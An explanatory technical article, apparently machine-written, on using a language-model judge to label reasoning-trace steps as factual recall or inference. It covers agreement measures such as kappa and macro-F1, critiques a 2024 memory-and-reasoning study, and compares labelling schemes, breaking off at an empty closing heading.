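# Using a language model to label reasoning text as factual recall or inference: procedure, reliability and error

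## The labelling task and how agreement is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their working before answering. Researchers call this a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and read it for clues about how the model reached its answer and where it went wrong. One systematic way to read a trace is to split it into steps, usually single sentences, and sort them by what they contribute. A recall step introduces a fact, formula or definition that does not come from anything earlier. An inference step derives something from the question or from earlier steps. Traces can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers usually have a second language model, called the judge, do the sorting.

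### A four-step example

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide a model's work on a problem into the query (everything the model receives), the trace and the answer. A small case comes from Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, who built REVEAL, a collection of traces with human labels. The query asks whether California or Texas has the bigger population. Slightly shortened, and with labels added, the trace runs:

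| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texas has 39.53m people. | recall |
| 2 | California has 39.24m people. | recall |
| 3 | Thus Texas has more people. | inference |
| 4 | So the answer is Texas. | inference |

Steps 1 and 2 are recall because the question supplies neither number, so the model had to bring them in. Step 3 compares the two numbers and needs nothing else. Step 4 does hardly any work, but what it states follows from step 3, so with only two labels to choose from it goes under inference. (Some schemes give the final answer a label of its own.)

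The figure for Texas is wrong. California has more people, and the trace ends in the wrong answer. Step 1 is still a recall step, because the label records where a step's content comes from, not whether it is true. Jacovi and colleagues define "attribution" steps as those whose content should be checked against an outside source, and a false claim needs checking at least as much as a true one. One attribution step in their data is the false claim that "a maradona" is a basketball move (it is a football move). Step 3 counts as correct logic because its conclusion follows from the two numbers. Together, the labels and a verdict on each step show that the error is in the recalled fact and not in the inference.

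The label also depends on the step's context. If the question had stated both populations, step 1 would not be recall, because the model would be repeating what it had read. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reserves its label "Fact" for knowledge that is independent of the context and of earlier steps. A judge therefore needs to see the question to label the step properly. Some steps are mixed, meaning that they combine recall and inference, as in "Texas, with its 39.53m people, is bigger than California". The people who define the categories have to decide how to label them.

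### What the labels are for

Labelling steps as recall or inference can help diagnose why a model gets answers wrong. Better facts might help if the errors mostly come from false recall steps, but not if the facts are right and the inferences are bad. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, examined one small model's errors this way and attributed most of them to reasoning. They also had a larger model label steps as memory or reasoning, then trained smaller models on the labelled text.

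Other researchers want to compare subjects, models or training methods. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the facts in each step separately from the step's progress towards the answer, instead of giving the step one label. On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy was more closely related to the knowledge score than to the reasoning score. Lee and colleagues used eight labels, plus labels for the links between steps, to compare five models on mathematics, science and argument. They found that traces on the same subject resembled each other more than traces from the same model did. Most tasks need some knowledge and some reasoning, so these comparisons are a matter of degree, and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places whole tasks along a continuum from "knowledge-centric" to "reasoning-centric".

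### Why a model does the labelling

People do label small samples by hand, but they are slow. Annotating one step of REVEAL took 300 to 600 seconds, and each step received five annotations. The annotators also judged relevance and logic and wrote out their reasons, so choosing only between recall and inference would be faster. Lee and colleagues labelled about 2,100 steps by hand and then had models label 247,700. At 300 seconds a step, one person would need more than 20,000 hours to label the larger set. Running the models cost about $2,600, or roughly one cent a step, including splitting up the traces and labelling the links. The difference in cost is greater for specialist material. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour.

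Simple rules are even cheaper, but they match wording. A rule that looks for "thus" would catch step 3 of the Texas trace but miss the same inference in a sentence without the word. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason evaluators turned to language models, which can follow written instructions about meaning and apply the same prompt to any number of items.

Most of the literature on "LLM-as-a-judge" is about grading, where the model scores an answer or picks the better of two. Labelling reasoning steps as recall or inference is closer to annotation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes models that evaluate other models' output from models that annotate text no model wrote. Recall/inference labelling fits neither category exactly, because it is annotation of model-written text.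 Evidence from grading may or may not apply to it.

Judges also make mistakes, some of them systematic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt and to the position of items as known problems, and criticizes most evaluation pipelines for either treating the judge's output as the truth or correcting it with rules of thumb. To check the judge, people label a sample too. Their majority vote on each step is the human reference label, and agreement is how often the judge matches it.

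### Measuring agreement on 100 steps

Suppose people label 100 steps and mark 60 as recall and 40 as inference. (The numbers are invented, but the split is close to REVEAL's, which is 59% attribution, 40% logic and 1% both.) The judge then labels the same steps:

| | Judge: recall | Judge: inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: recall | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People: inference | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

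Accuracy is the share of steps on which the two agree, here (54 + 26)/100 = 80%.

The detection rate takes one class at a time: of the steps people put in a class, what share does the judge put there too? For recall steps it is 54/60 = 90%, and for inference steps 26/40 = 65%. So this judge finds nearly all the recall steps and misses more than a third of the inferences, which nobody could guess from the 80%. (Statisticians call the detection rate "recall", an unfortunate word in this setting.)

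The judge labels 14 inference steps as recall and only 6 recall steps as inference, so it counts 54 + 14 = 68 recall steps where people counted 60. A researcher with only the judge's labels would overstate how much of the text is recalled fact. The error in the total is the difference between the two kinds of mistake, which can fall to zero even as the labels get worse. A correct total is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because a judge with 14 mistakes in each direction would count exactly 60 recall steps and have 28 labels wrong.

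Some of the 80% is also luck. Imagine that the judge never read the steps and dealt out its 68 recall labels and 32 inference labels at random. It would still match people on recall for 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.408 of the steps and on inference for 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.128, which makes 0.536 in all. Cohen's kappa takes this out. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

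$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} = \frac{0.264}{0.464} \approx 0.57.$$

Random labelling would fall 46.4 percentage points short of perfect agreement, and the judge's agreement is 26.4 points higher than random labelling would give. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values are possible.

Chance agreement falls as the number of labels grows, so kappas from different schemes are hard to compare. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge sort the links between steps, rather than the steps themselves, into six classes. The judge matched the majority vote of three annotators, one of them also a language model, on 85.3% of links, with a kappa of 0.82. Their table implies a chance agreement of only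 about 19%. If chance agreement were 53.6%, as in the two-label example, the same 85.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.68.

The remaining common measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of the judge's labels in that class that are right. It equals twice the number of agreed steps divided by the sum of the two totals for that class. F1 is 108/(60 + 68) = 0.84 for factual recall and 52/(40 + 32) = 0.72 for inference. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.78, with the smaller class counting as much as the larger.

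### When one class dominates

If 95 of 100 algebra steps are inference and 5 are recall, a judge that always answers "inference" has an accuracy of 95%. Its detection rate for recall steps is zero, its kappa is zero because chance agreement is also 95%, and its macro-F1 is 0.49. Other labelling tasks have the same problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a rating task where an annotator who always gave the most common score would be right 89% of the time. In REVEAL, 98.6% of steps were relevant to their question, and every model that Jacovi and colleagues asked to identify the irrelevant ones defaulted to the majority answer.

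Kappa and macro-F1 both expose the lazy judge. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which checks labels for false statements about aerial and satellite images, prefers kappa to accuracy for this reason. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that both measures also move with the mix of classes, even when the judge behaves exactly as before. They are right, and the invented judge shows it. Keep its detection rates at 90% and 65%, and give it 200 steps, of which 180 are recall and 20 inference. It gets 162 and 13 of them right:

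| | 60% recall, 40% inference | 90% recall, 10% inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 87.5% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Mean of the two detection rates | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Kappa can fall sharply when the mix of labels is more uneven. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 between one judge and human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 on a much rarer kind. The paper attributes the low value to rarity, which seems a little generous to the judge. When disagreements are few, kappa falls below zero only if the judge and the annotators never agree on a positive case, and the judge's purpose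 is to find those cases.

Collot and colleagues recommend the mean of the detection rates, which they call balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, 8.3% of the items were safety violations. A judge that caught 57% of the violations scored higher on accuracy and macro-F1 than one that caught 76%, but lower on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is a good choice for ranking judges, but it does not show which label a judge wrongly assigns more often. If the invented judge's rates were swapped, so that it found 65% of recall steps and 90% of inferences, its balanced accuracy would stay at 77.5%, but it would report 43 recall steps in the original 100 instead of 68.

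## A two-label judge in use: the memory and reasoning study of 2024

In a published study, Jin and colleagues used a judge much like the invented one. Their language model sorted single sentences into factual knowledge and reasoning, and it too matched the expected label more often for facts. This is the simplest form of recall/inference labelling, with two labels and no category for mixed steps. The labelling was a check within a larger project that aimed to train small models to keep recall and reasoning apart as they write, which might improve their answers and would make errors easier to locate.

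### Where the tags come from

The study used three sets of questions. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that leave the intermediate steps unstated ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?"), CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. Jin and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and asked for a plan leading to that answer. GPT-4o had to tag each step "memory" if it needed factual knowledge or "reason" if it needed reasoning. It also wrote a query for each memory step, and then answered the queries in separate calls using a second prompt.

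One of the resulting traces addresses whether mixed martial arts comes entirely from the Roman Colosseum games. Three memory steps describe the sport, the Roman games and the sport's modern rules. Two reason steps then compare them and conclude that the sport does not come entirely from the games.

Jin and colleagues trained three small open models, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the labeled traces. In the training text, a marker before each step gives its type, and the final answer has its own marker. Given a new question, a trained model writes each marker before the step it labels. The marker is therefore a prediction of the step's type, and the model can still write an inference after a memory marker.

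The tags carry some information. When Jin and colleagues shuffled them during training, average answer accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.8% for LLaMA-2-7B and from 82.3% to 79.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The second drop is small. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 2.6 points, or about four questions, since the test portion is a fifth of 817 questions.

### The judge's prompt

To check whether the text matched the tags, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, with a prompt only a few lines long. The prompt defines factual knowledge as information that "aligns with objective reality" and that evidence or observation can verify, with scientific facts and historical events as examples. Taken literally, this definition excludes false claims, so the wrong population figure for Texas would not count as factual knowledge. The same definition appears word for word in GPT-4o's prompt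 for writing the tagged plans. The judge is then given a sentence and must return 0 for factual knowledge or 1 for a reasoning process. The prompt does not define reasoning and gives no labelled examples.

The judge sees only the sentence, not the question or the earlier steps, which matters especially for inferences. In one trace from the trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, the question is how to get undercover police in the United States to identify themselves. The model states in a memory step that the law does not require them to. Two steps later, in a step tagged reason, it picks option D because undercover officers have no such obligation. In the trace, that step is an inference from the recalled law to one of the options, but on its own it reads much like a statement about American law, so a judge could reasonably return 0.

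### How often the judge and the tags agreed

The table shows how often the judge's label matched the tag for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The one-shot columns are for the same model without the training, prompted with one worked example and an instruction to keep the two kinds of step apart.

| | Trained: memory | Trained: reason | One-shot: memory | One-shot: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 94% | 71% | 93% | 67% |
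| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 78% | 83% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | 89% | 74% | 88% | 62% |

Jin and colleagues call these figures accuracy because they treat the judge as correct and test the tags against it. If the tags are the reference instead, the same figures are the judge's detection rates. Kappa is the same either way.

Training improved the separation, though a prompt with one example had already achieved most of it. The mean of the two rates rose from 80% to 82.5% on StrategyQA, from 78.5% to 84.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 75% to 81.5% on TruthfulQA. For memory steps, the gain was only one point on both StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, which could easily be chance.

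Answer accuracy is separate from these percentages and rose much more. On StrategyQA, it rose from 58.0% with the one-shot prompt to 78.0% after training, on CommonsenseQA from 56.0% to 82.3%, and on TruthfulQA from 54.0% to 86.6%. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse (both include a 78%), and confusing them would make the training seem to have separated recall from reasoning far better than it did.

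### From rates to counts

Jin and colleagues do not report a kappa for this judge, or how many steps it called factual in total. They do report the ratio of memory to reason steps in the trained model's output: 1:1 on StrategyQA, 1:5 on CommonsenseQA and 1:2 on TruthfulQA. If those ratios hold for the steps that the judge saw, the missing figures follow by arithmetic. Take 600 steps from CommonsenseQA:

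| | Judge: factual | Judge: reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: memory | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Tag: reason | 110 | 390 | 500 |
| Total | 201 | 399 | 600 |

The judge and the tags agree on 481 of the 600 steps, or 80.2%. Chance agreement is 61%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.802 - 0.610}{1 - 0.610} \approx 0.49.$$

The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives:

| Calculated from the reported rates and ratios | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
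|---|---|---|---|
| Steps tagged memory | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Steps the judge would call factual | 61.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Overall agreement | 82.5% | 80.2% | 79.0% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

CommonsenseQA has the highest mean detection rate of the three but the lowest kappa, because only about 17% of its steps are tagged memory. The disagreement between judge and tags affects the estimated share of recall more than it affects kappa. The judge labels about 34% of the steps factual, twice the share tagged memory. More than half of its factual labels (110 of 201) fall on steps tagged reason.

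The ratios look rounded, and the kappas would shift somewhat with exact values. The direction of the gap is less sensitive to rounding, since on all three benchmarks the judge would count more facts than the tags indicate as long as memory steps make up less than 70% of the total.

### Is the judge wrong, or the tag?

The 110 disputed steps could be mistakes by the judge or errors in the tags. If the judge did return 0 for the step about undercover police, that would be the judge's mistake. Another published trace appears to have a wrong tag. The question is where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and one step tagged reason explains that such doors control the flow of people and help keep out those without authorization. That is general knowledge with hardly any inference, so a judge that returned 0 would be right.

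About a third of the model's CommonsenseQA steps are recall if the tags are wrong on all 110 disputed steps, and a sixth are if the judge is wrong on all of them. Human labels for those steps would show the actual share, but Jin and colleagues do not report checking this judge against human labels.

The steps on which the judge and the tags agree would need checking too, because the two may share mistakes. The trained model learned its tags from GPT-4o, the judge is GPT-4o-mini, and both used the same definition. Agreement of around 80% shows that two related models apply one definition fairly similarly. How well either would match a careful human reader is unknown.

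The judge would probably also do worse on ordinary traces. All the text in this test came from a model that Jin and colleagues had trained or told to keep facts and reasoning in separate steps. Models usually write without such an instruction, so one step may contain both, and then neither label is correct.

### The claim that reasoning causes 98.3% of errors

Jin and colleagues then examined where the trained LLaMA-3.1-8B goes wrong. For each incorrect answer, they gave GPT-4o the question, the tagged trace and the correct answer, and told it to reply with either "reason" or "memory" to identify which labelled sentence contained the error. GPT-4o attributed 98.3% of the errors on StrategyQA to reasoning, 78.4% on CommonsenseQA and 78.9% on TruthfulQA. Jin and colleagues conclude that the LLaMA model uses its knowledge successfully but that its reasoning needs significant improvement.

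Here GPT-4o has to find a faulty step rather than label each step. It takes the faulty step's type from the tags, so a wrong tag gives the wrong type.

The error counts are fairly small. On StrategyQA, with 690 test questions and an accuracy of 78.0%, the model would have about 152 wrong answers, and 1.7% of those is two or three. On TruthfulQA it would have about 22 wrong answers, of which four or five would be memory errors.

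The percentages also need comparing with the mix of steps. On CommonsenseQA, five in six steps are tagged reason, so if wrong answers have the same mix of steps as the rest, picking a step at random would attribute the error to reasoning 83% of the time. GPT-4o did so slightly less often. Relative to the number of steps of each type, it attributed errors to memory about 1.4 times as often as to reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the model's knowledge is fine. On TruthfulQA, random picking would attribute errors to reasoning 67% of the time, so the 78.9% is some evidence of weaker reasoning, though it is based on very few errors.

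StrategyQA is different because its steps are half memory and half reason, so the mix cannot explain the 98.3% figure. The figure could be roughly right, since many of the questions depend on well-known facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may recall easily and then combine badly. But the set-up also pushes GPT-4o towards the same answer in at least three ways.

One reason GPT-4o may pick the wrong step as the source of an error is that a wrong conclusion is always easy to see. GPT-4o has the correct answer, and the step that contradicts it is normally a reason step near the end. In the Texas trace that would be step 3, although the error is in step 1. To pick step 1, GPT-4o has to detect that the figure is false, and the prompt contains no evidence to check it against.

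Steps tagged reason also contain facts. On StrategyQA, the GPT-4o-mini judge labeled 29% of these steps as factual knowledge. If the judge was right about those 29% and errors were spread evenly over the reason steps, about 28 of the 98.3 percentage points attributed to reason steps would belong to factual statements. The share of errors due to recall would then be closer to 30% than 2%. Both assumptions are rough, but the published figures do not rule this out.

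The third problem is facts that the model leaves out. Jin and colleagues illustrate their error analysis with the revolving-door question, to which the correct answer is a bank. The model recalls that revolving doors are common in department stores, malls and office buildings, and answers "department store". Jin and colleagues judge its knowledge correct and place the error in the last two steps, both tagged reason. But the trace leaves out the one fact the question depends on, which is that banks use revolving doors for security. The model may lack this fact, or it may have failed to recall it. Since no step contains the missing fact, a judge choosing between the existing steps will tend to count the omission as bad reasoning.

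Human annotators looking at similar questions found more problems with facts than with logic. Jacovi and colleagues drew a quarter of REVEAL's questions from StrategyQA. In their main set, 77.3% of the traces had at least one factual step that the supplied Wikipedia passages did not fully support, while 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. Of 40 unsupported steps that they examined closely, 19 were false. About 38.6% of the factual steps were unsupported, so if that sample is typical, some 18% of the factual steps were both unsupported and false. By comparison, 12.5% of the logic steps were incorrect.

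The comparison is loose because REVEAL's traces come from older models such as GPT-3 and include right answers as well as wrong ones, and because another quarter of the questions ask for estimates that are difficult to check by design. It does not refute the 98.3% figure, but it makes it unwise to conclude from that figure that better facts would not help the model. A more direct test would replace each suspect fact with a true one, let the model continue from there, and count how often the answer changes.

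### How later studies divide knowledge from reasoning

Two later studies pursue the same distinction without a judge that returns 0 or 1. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* scores the two separately, so the judge doesn't have to choose between them. GPT-4o splits the trace into steps, extracts the knowledge in each and turns it into a question. The system looks up the answer in medical textbooks, and GPT-4o then decides whether the step is consistent with it. The knowledge score is the share of steps that pass. This is a clear improvement on asking GPT-4o which step is to blame, because the system can now catch a false fact by checking it against an outside source, although the score still depends on GPT-4o to extract the knowledge and judge consistency.

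The reasoning score is less convincing. After each step, a separate model computes the perplexity of the correct answer, a number that falls as the answer becomes more probable. The gain from a step is the drop in perplexity, and a trace of $t$ steps gets the average gain:

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1} - \mathrm{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0 - \mathrm{PPL}_t}{t}.$$

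The second equality holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The score for the trace therefore depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. Splitting the same text into twice as many steps would halve the score. In the study, supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) lowered the score by 38.9% on average, but longer traces alone could produce a drop of that size. The paper mentions redundant steps as a cause. The score also doesn't isolate inference, because a recalled fact that settles the question makes the correct answer more probable too.

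*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* cites Jin and colleagues and objects that training a model to write such markers changes how it naturally works. It instead leaves the model unchanged and measures its internal activity, such as how widely each layer spreads its attention over the question. Its continuum runs from retrieval, where the model has to transform the information little or not at all, to reasoning, where it has to compose, calculate or compare. The objection is fair for the trained LLaMA but does not apply to the judge, which could label text from any model. The internal measurements cannot replace the judge because they describe whole benchmarks, which the researchers had sorted by hand into knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric ones, and do not label individual steps.

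## Choosing the categories and the unit of text

Some of the disagreement between judge and tags in the study by Jin and colleagues probably comes from the definitions. For example, a sentence about revolving doors can count as general knowledge under one definition and as part of an explanation under another. Before writing a prompt, a researcher has to decide what counts as recall, what to do with sentences that are neither recall nor inference, how long a step is, and how much of the trace the judge reads. Published studies have made different choices, which change the labels.

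### Truth, new information or transformation

Jin and colleagues count only true statements as factual knowledge, so a judge that follows their prompt has to label the false claim "Texas has 39.53m people" as reasoning, although it contains none. Labeling it factual would be more sensible but would contradict the prompt. This problem affects false factual claims, which matter most to anyone looking for factual errors.

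Jacovi and colleagues avoid the problem by judging truth in a separate task. For each step in REVEAL, annotators chose whether it brings new information, "only makes logical inferences based on the question or previous steps", or does both. Under this scheme, the false population figure counts as new information.

Their formal definition, which goes by whether a step needs checking against an outside source, can give a different result for common knowledge. That a civil war takes place within a single country is new information if nobody has mentioned it yet, but many people would see no need to look it up. In about a quarter of the 199 attribution steps with low agreement, some annotators had not applied world knowledge of this kind that others took for granted. (They were disagreeing about whether the evidence supported the step, not about its type, but the same uncertainty could affect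 both.)

Only 1% of REVEAL's steps are labelled "both", probably because of how the traces were made. Jacovi and colleagues prompted the models with worked examples that they had written to be simple, and chose a format in which sentences separate easily into steps. They describe sentences that combine knowledge and logic as a harder case, which may need an extra stage to separate the claims. Ordinary traces are likely to contain many more of these sentences.

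*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* uses a continuum based on how much information has to change, and defines retrieval as the end with little or no change. Sorting by this definition is debatable even for whole benchmarks. For example, the paper puts QASC, a set of school science questions designed to test reasoning across several facts, in the knowledge-centric group. The definition has two further problems when applied to single sentences. The judge sees only the text, not the process that produced it. Copying a number from the question would also count as retrieval, just like remembering one from training, because it involves no transformation.

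### Schemes with more than two labels

Long traces also contain plans, doubts and checks, which are not clearly recall or inference. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sort sentences into eight functions, which they illustrate with the area of a circle:

| Function | Example, shortened |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | I need the area of a circle with radius 5 cm. |
| Plan generation | I'll apply the area formula. |
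| Fact retrieval | The formula is A = πr². |
| Active computation | Substituting r = 5 gives 25π. |
| Uncertainty management | Wait, I made a mistake earlier. |
| Result consolidation | So the area is 25π square cm. |
| Self checking | Let me verify that. |
| Final answer emission | Therefore, the answer is… |

GPT-4o received the problem and the whole trace, split into numbered sentences. For each sentence, it returned one or more of these tags (or "unknown") and a list of the earlier sentences which that sentence depended on. The list makes it easy to check the tags for consistency, since a sentence that only recalls a fact should not depend on anything earlier.

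The prompt defines the fact retrieval tag as "recalling facts, formulas, problem details (without immediate computation)". The tag therefore includes a radius copied from the question, which is not factual recall, but excludes a recalled formula that the model uses in the same sentence.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the scheme to 20 traces in which a small reasoning model worked on ten difficult mathematics problems. Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. With only two labels, the measured share of recall depends on how plans and doubts are treated. Recall is 20% of sentences if everything except fact retrieval counts as inference, but 38% (20.1/52.8) if only fact retrieval and active computation are counted.

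Keeping plans and expressions of uncertainty separate from inference also avoids overstating how much inference affects the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue its traces 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it, and found that plans and expressions of uncertainty affected the answer more than facts or computations did.

The scheme builds on the six labels in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025): initializing, deduction, adding-knowledge, example-testing, uncertainty-estimation and backtracking. Adding-knowledge means enriching the current approach with recalled facts, and deduction means taking a deductive step from the current approach and assumptions. Venhoff and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to split any sentence that shows more than one behaviour.

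In the published examples, GPT-4o sometimes follows this rule. In a card problem, it split a sentence after "I remember that probability problems often involve combinations" and labelled that part adding-knowledge. It labelled the rest, about starting with how combinations work, as deduction, though that part reads more like a plan. In a riddle about a map, GPT-4o did not split a sentence that begins with the fact that forests are made of trees and continues "so if there are no trees, it isn't really a forest". It labelled the whole sentence adding-knowledge, including the inference. It also labelled another piece of the same trace as deduction, though that piece only quotes the riddle's third clue.

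Labels with similar names can also mean different things in different schemes. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, adapt the eight functions into four behaviours: propose, deduce, verify and backtrack. None of these covers recall, so a remembered formula presumably counts as deduce whenever it moves the solution forward. They report that 62.0% of steps in DeepSeek-R1 traces are deduce, against 74.6% for gpt-oss-120b, but neither figure estimates how much of the text is inference in the sense used here.

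It is not known how closely people would agree with GPT-4o's labels in either of the two larger schemes. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge occasional false positives and false negatives, and suggest human validation as future work. Bogdan and colleagues give the full prompt but no human comparison alongside it. As a different check, they trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's label for a sentence from the reasoning model's internal activity, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.71. The labels must therefore track something in the model, but not necessarily the intended category, because a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels also learns any consistent mistakes in them.

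### Six hard cases

The next table applies the five definitions to six sentences. The entries are based on reading the written definitions, not on labels from a judge or annotator. The columns are, in the order above, the truth test of Jin and colleagues, REVEAL's question about new information, the transformation test, the eight functions and the six behaviours.

| Sentence | Truth | New information | Transformation | Eight functions | Six behaviours |
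|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact: "Texas has 39.53m people." | none fits | new | retrieval | fact retrieval | adding-knowledge |
| Formula recalled and applied: "The area is πr², so with r = 5 it is 25π." | no mixed label | both | reasoning | active computation | split in two |
| Restated premise: "Remember, California has 39.24m people." | factual | only infers, by elimination | retrieval | fact retrieval or consolidation | none fits |
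| Detail copied from the question: "The circle has a radius of 5 cm." | unclear | only infers, by elimination | retrieval | fact retrieval or problem setup | initializing |
| Common-sense generalisation: "People carry umbrellas when it rains." | factual | new | retrieval | fact retrieval | adding-knowledge |
| Memorised result phrased as a deduction: "So the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050." | factual | unclear | unclear | active computation or fact retrieval | deduction or adding-knowledge |

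Two of the six sentences count as recall under the new-information test, one is mixed and one is in doubt. Four count as retrieval under the transformation test, and a fifth might. A researcher could therefore double the share of recall in this small sample by switching from the first test to the second.

Recalled formulas matter most in mathematics, where a model often introduces a formula by using it. The transformation test and the eight functions both label such a sentence as calculation, so the recalled formula is not counted (unless GPT-4o adds a second tag, which it is allowed to do). REVEAL's "both" label does count it.

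Repeated material doesn't fit well in any scheme. A sentence that repeats California's population adds no new information and infers nothing, so REVEAL's annotators would have to choose whichever category fits least badly. Under the truth test, the repeated figure counts as a fact each time the model mentions it, because it is still true. This could inflate the recall count considerably in a long trace that often repeats the same numbers.

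All five definitions treat the umbrella sentence as recall, but a judge told to look for "reasoning" may well label such a sentence as reasoning, because common sense tends to appear in the middle of an explanation. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* similarly puts CommonsenseQA in its reasoning-centric group, although the questions depend on generalisations like the one in the umbrella sentence.

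The sum of 5,050 is a famous result, and a model could have remembered it or worked it out. If the trace shows no working, the text doesn't show which. The word "so" is poor evidence of inference, since writers put it before all kinds of sentences. In the card problem, one sentence begins with "So" but states what probability is in general, and GPT-4o correctly labeled it adding-knowledge. A codebook can at best define the label by what the text shows and give a rule for results stated without working.

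### Scoring each step twice

The two separate scores in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* are an alternative to choosing one class per step. With $c_i$ equal to 1 if step $i$ passes the textbook check and 0 if not, the knowledge score, or Knowledge Index, is

$$\mathrm{KI} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i.$$

The reasoning score, or Information Gain, is the average fall per step in the perplexity of the correct answer. If that answer has $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and probability $P_i$ after step $i$, its perplexity is $\mathrm{PPL}_i = P_i^{-1/N}$.

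This approach can handle mixed steps. A step that recalls a false fact but still moves towards the right answer gets a low knowledge score and a high gain, as in one of the paper's examples.

The approach still involves a decision about categories, in the prompt that extracts the knowledge. GPT-4o has to write "None" for a step without specific medical knowledge, such as a description of the patient's condition. It has to write a query for an inference or diagnosis based on medical knowledge, so an inference that relies on an unstated fact is scored for knowledge. The index also depends on how the "None" steps are counted. Suppose 4 of 10 steps have no query and 5 of the other 6 are correct. The index is 50% if the four count as failures, 90% if they count as passes and 83% if they are left out.

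The gain gives too much weight to steps that start from a low probability. With a one-token answer, a step that raises the probability from 1% to 2% lowers the perplexity from 100 to 50, a gain of 50. A step that raises it from 50% to 100% also doubles the probability, and makes the answer certain, but gains only 1. In the paper's comparison of trained models, the average gain is about 9 on MedMCQA and below 0.2 on MedQA, both sets of medical exam questions. MedMCQA alone accounts for about four-fifths of the average over five benchmarks.

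Someone who only wants to count recall and inference can get the same flexibility more simply by asking whether each step brings in a fact and, separately, whether it derives something. A step is mixed if both answers are yes, while plans, doubts and repetitions get a no to both.

### How much text gets one label

Most studies label sentences. Jacovi and colleagues split the traces with standard software, which takes little compute and gives the same pieces every time. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than single tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. But some sentences contain both recall and inference, and how a study labels them can change the result substantially.

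A text of 100 sentences might have 50 that are recall, 30 that are inference and 20 that mix the two. The share of recall is 50% if the mixed sentences count as inference and 70% if they count as recall. Splitting each mixed sentence into a recall part and an inference part gives 120 pieces, of which 70, or 58%, are recall.

Cutting sentences into clauses is the better solution when the cuts are reliable. But if the judge chooses the cuts while labelling, people may cut the same text in different places, and their labels will not line up with the judge's. If the judge is asked to copy out the text with labels inserted, as Venhoff and colleagues do, it may also change the text. In their riddle example, the annotated version contains three sentences, including one about a dry riverbed, that are missing from the response printed above it. GPT-4o may have rewritten the text, or the paper's two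 versions may come from different drafts. Either way, it is safer to fix and number the pieces in advance and have the judge return only numbers and labels.

Labeled text can also be measured in tokens instead of pieces. Venhoff and colleagues report shares of sentences when they compare models and shares of tokens when they test their interventions. Splitting a sentence in two does not change the number of tokens, so the token share depends less on where the text is split, but it gives long calculations more weight than short facts.

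Units longer than a sentence are more likely to mix recall and inference. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, GPT-4o groups one or more sentences into a step and describes the "action" the step takes. It is instructed to include specific medical knowledge or procedures in the action. This could lead GPT-4o to add knowledge that the trace only implies, and the model that wrote the trace would then get credit or blame for facts it never stated.

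### What the judge reads

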